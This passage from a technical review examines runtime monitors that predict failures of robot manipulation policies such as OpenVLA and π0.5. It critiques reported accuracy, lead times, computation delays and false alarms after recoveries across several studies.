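For failure detection they chose nine LIBERO-90 tasks on which the policy π0.5 succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, and calibrated on 20 rollouts per task. The better of their two versions had an accuracy of 0.794, a TWA of 0.643 and a detection time of 0.474, nearly halfway to the time limit. It beat all five baselines on all three measures. If the detection time covers only caught failures, as in the work of Römer, Kobras and colleagues, the formula above implies that the monitor caught roughly 64% of failures and flagged only about 5% of successes. On the second set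 of tasks, the method only matched the best baseline that used a single policy, and ensembles of two trained policies did better.

### Looking for the last fifteen steps

Mahato and Ren measure time back from the failure. They fitted a logistic regression to one internal layer of OpenVLA to recognise steps shortly before a logged failure, then tested it on the last 15 steps. In failed rollouts with a black rectangle over part of the image, it ranked those steps above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Disagreement between the actions OpenVLA chose for slightly shifted copies of an image had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

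This is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems, because the rollouts used for fitting and testing shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so some may have been nearly identical. In a separate experiment, the robot executed a dummy action whenever the monitor gave a warning, which made the rollouts diverge, and the AUROC fell to 0.815. On rollouts with a shaking camera instead of a black rectangle, it was 0.689.

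The way failures are timed also favours the monitor. Mahato and Ren's software logs a stall when the robot has barely moved closer to its target over 25 steps. If the robot gets stuck at step 100, the software logs the failure at step 125, so the 15-step window starts at step 110. The monitor could get its high score on such a failure just by detecting that the robot is already stuck.

In the same study, the best layer's first warning with the dummy action came an average of 182 steps before the logged failure, although the monitor was fitted to recognise only the last 20 steps. The monitor averaged ten warnings per rollout, so most of that lead probably comes from warnings unrelated to the failure.

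The warning rate on unaltered images supports this reading. The monitor gave 3.32 warnings per rollout on these images, each lasting three steps, and they covered 2.63% of all steps. That implies rollouts of about 380 steps, with a warning about every 115 steps. A monitor that gave warnings at random at this rate would typically give its first nearly 200 steps before a failure at step 300. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed often on unaltered images, but a long lead time means little when a monitor warns this often.

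### A rise before a dropped cable

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* contains the clearest published example of a warning before a drop. In a recording of a two-armed robot that unplugged the wrong cable and then dropped it, the world model's uncertainty rose rapidly while the grippers still held the cable.

The paper gives no lead time in seconds for this example. The rise in uncertainty is also hard to interpret because, in the same recording, uncertainty rose during three attempts to grab a cable, all of which the robot abandoned without harm. Grab attempts made up only a small part of the training data, so their rarity probably caused these increases. A threshold low enough to flag them would lengthen the measured lead time, but the first flag would have little to do with the drop.

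Across all 16 test recordings, the monitor correctly classified 95% of failures and 88% of successes on average, using thresholds from 32 random splits of the calibration data. Every threshold was tested on the same nine failures, so the 95% is much less certain than a reader might assume from the number of repetitions. Because a human operator controlled the robot remotely throughout, the uncertainty shows that the situation was unusual for the world model, but not whether it would have been unusual for a learned policy.

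### Which failures give early warning

None of these studies breaks lead time down by type of failure, but their examples suggest, roughly as one would expect, that an early warning is possible only if something the monitor measures changes before the damage is done.

Gradual drift is the most favourable case for early warning. On the chair task, rollouts failed when the chair turned too far, for instance because the robot did not push at the centre of the backrest. The angle can build up over several pushes and become more visible in each new camera image. Römer, Kobras and colleagues achieved their highest accuracy on this task, though it had only about seven failures.

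Errors in the approach can also be visible early. A gripper heading for the wrong side of a cup may be in an unusual position a second or more before it touches anything. But if the approach looks normal and the gripper misses the handle by a centimetre, there may be nothing unfamiliar to detect until the gripper rises without the cup.

The pretzel task shows that lead time can vary even within one task. Eight of its ten failures followed a change in the rope's starting position, which was visible in the first camera image. In the other two, the experimenters had twisted the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent. Nothing looked wrong until the robot had laid down one end and the rope began to spring back, so no monitor that relies on camera images could have predicted those two failures from the first frame.

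A flag on the first frame isn't necessarily a good prediction of failure. PCA-kmeans raised its first flags on the pretzel task after only 1% of the time limit, but it was mostly detecting changes in the scene. Across all five tasks, it also flagged 76% of successful runs.

Slips and drops give the least warning. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, the score jumps as a square nut slips out of the gripper and, in another task, as the hammer falls. The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that the flags match what people see, but it also means that the lead time in these examples is close to zero. Sudden contact, such as the arm hitting an edge hidden from the camera, is probably similar, although none of these experiments isolates it. Touch sensors or microphones might detect a loosening grip sooner than a camera can, and the paper suggests both as possible improvements.

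The cable fell suddenly, but the robot had been pulling on the wrong cable beforehand. For a monitor, how long the robot has been behaving unusually matters more than how quickly the object falls.

### From steps to seconds

Fifteen steps is a short time on a moving robot. Mahato and Ren tested on LIBERO-10, which runs at 20 control steps per second in Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık's experiments. At that rate the window lasts

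15 steps / 20 steps per second = 0.75 seconds

A warning on the first step of the window leaves 0.75 seconds before the logged failure, and one in the middle leaves less than 0.4 seconds. The monitor, the robot and perhaps a person all have to react within that time.

Computing the score takes up some of the warning time, so the table subtracts published computing times from the full 0.75 seconds. Because those times come from different policies and graphics cards, they give only a rough estimate of the delay.

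| Score | Time to compute | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 0.04 s | 0.71 s |
| Disagreement between two copies of a policy | 0.09 s added to each decision | 0.66 s |
| STAC with 256 sampled plans | 1.45 s | none, 0.70 s late |
| Coherent Moment Propagation on π0.5 | 1.85 s | none, 1.10 s late |

The last method is too slow for live monitoring. It takes 1.85 seconds to score one decision, and a moving robot would complete 37 control steps in that time. Its detection time of 0.474 comes from a simulator, where the scene presumably waits for the calculation to finish. On a physical robot, the arm would have to pause before every new plan, or the alarm would arrive later than the published figure. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that real-time estimation remains an open problem and consider the computation time more acceptable for offline uses, such as choosing training demonstrations.

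Römer, Seeliger and colleagues found that accuracy traded off against speed on their real-robot tasks. Four copies of the policy gave an accuracy of 0.78 and added 251 milliseconds to each decision. Two copies gave 0.73 and added 89 milliseconds. Adding random noise to the weights of one policy, instead of training a second, cut the delay to 29 milliseconds and the accuracy to 0.68. If the warning comes only half a second before the failure, the faster, less accurate version could well prevent more damage.

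Infrequent scoring also delays warnings. If a policy carries out ten actions before planning again, a monitor that scores only at each planning step gets a new score every half second and may miss the first half second of the window. Requiring two high scores in a row, as Mahato and Ren do, would then use up the rest of the window.

The time between the warning and the failure has to be long enough for the robot or operator to respond. If the arm takes 0.2 seconds to brake, a fast monitor could still stop it in time. If a person needs two seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the controls, the warning would have to come more than 40 steps before the failure. These response times are assumptions and will vary between robots and operators.

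Stopping the robot before a failure doesn't always prevent it. If a cup is already slipping, an arm that stops moving will still drop it. Stopping is most useful before contact, when the gripper is approaching the wrong object or the wrong side of the target.

### When the rollout recovers after a flag

Standard metrics count every flag in a successful rollout as a false alarm, even if something went wrong and the policy fixed it. In one towel-folding test in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, a person pulled the towel out of position after the first fold. The training data included some recoveries of this kind, and the policy still succeeded in 90% of 50 such rollouts. A monitor that flagged every pull and nothing else would have caught all five failures, but its other 45 flags would have counted as false alarms.

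Whether those 45 flags are mistakes depends on what the alarm does. If it stops the arm and calls an operator, they waste the operator's time, because the policy would have succeeded without help. They may be useful if the alarm only slows the arm for a second or marks the recording for later review. It would therefore help to report flags after a visible disturbance separately from flags in rollouts where nothing unusual happened.

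Smoothing the scores over time removes some of the flags on brief problems. When Römer, Kobras and colleagues used only the latest score instead of the sum of several recent ones, the monitor flagged most of the successful rollouts and warned of real failures only slightly earlier.

Recoveries can also inflate lead time. Suppose the gripper bumps the cup at 4 seconds and the monitor raises a flag, but the cup stays upright. The arm then picks it up normally and drops it at 20 seconds for an unrelated reason. Measuring from the first flag gives a lead time of 16 seconds, although the monitor gave no warning of the drop. A fairer measure would count only flags within a fixed period before the failure, say three seconds, and compare their frequency with that in three-second stretches of successful rollouts.

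An operator watching live has to judge a flag before the outcome is known. A falling OOD score doesn't prove that the policy has recovered. The world model's uncertainty returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view. A reward model's progress estimate could help if it is still reliable in that state. If progress starts rising again after a flag, the policy has probably recovered. If progress stays flat while the OOD score returns to normal, a dropped object such as a cup may be lying out of view.
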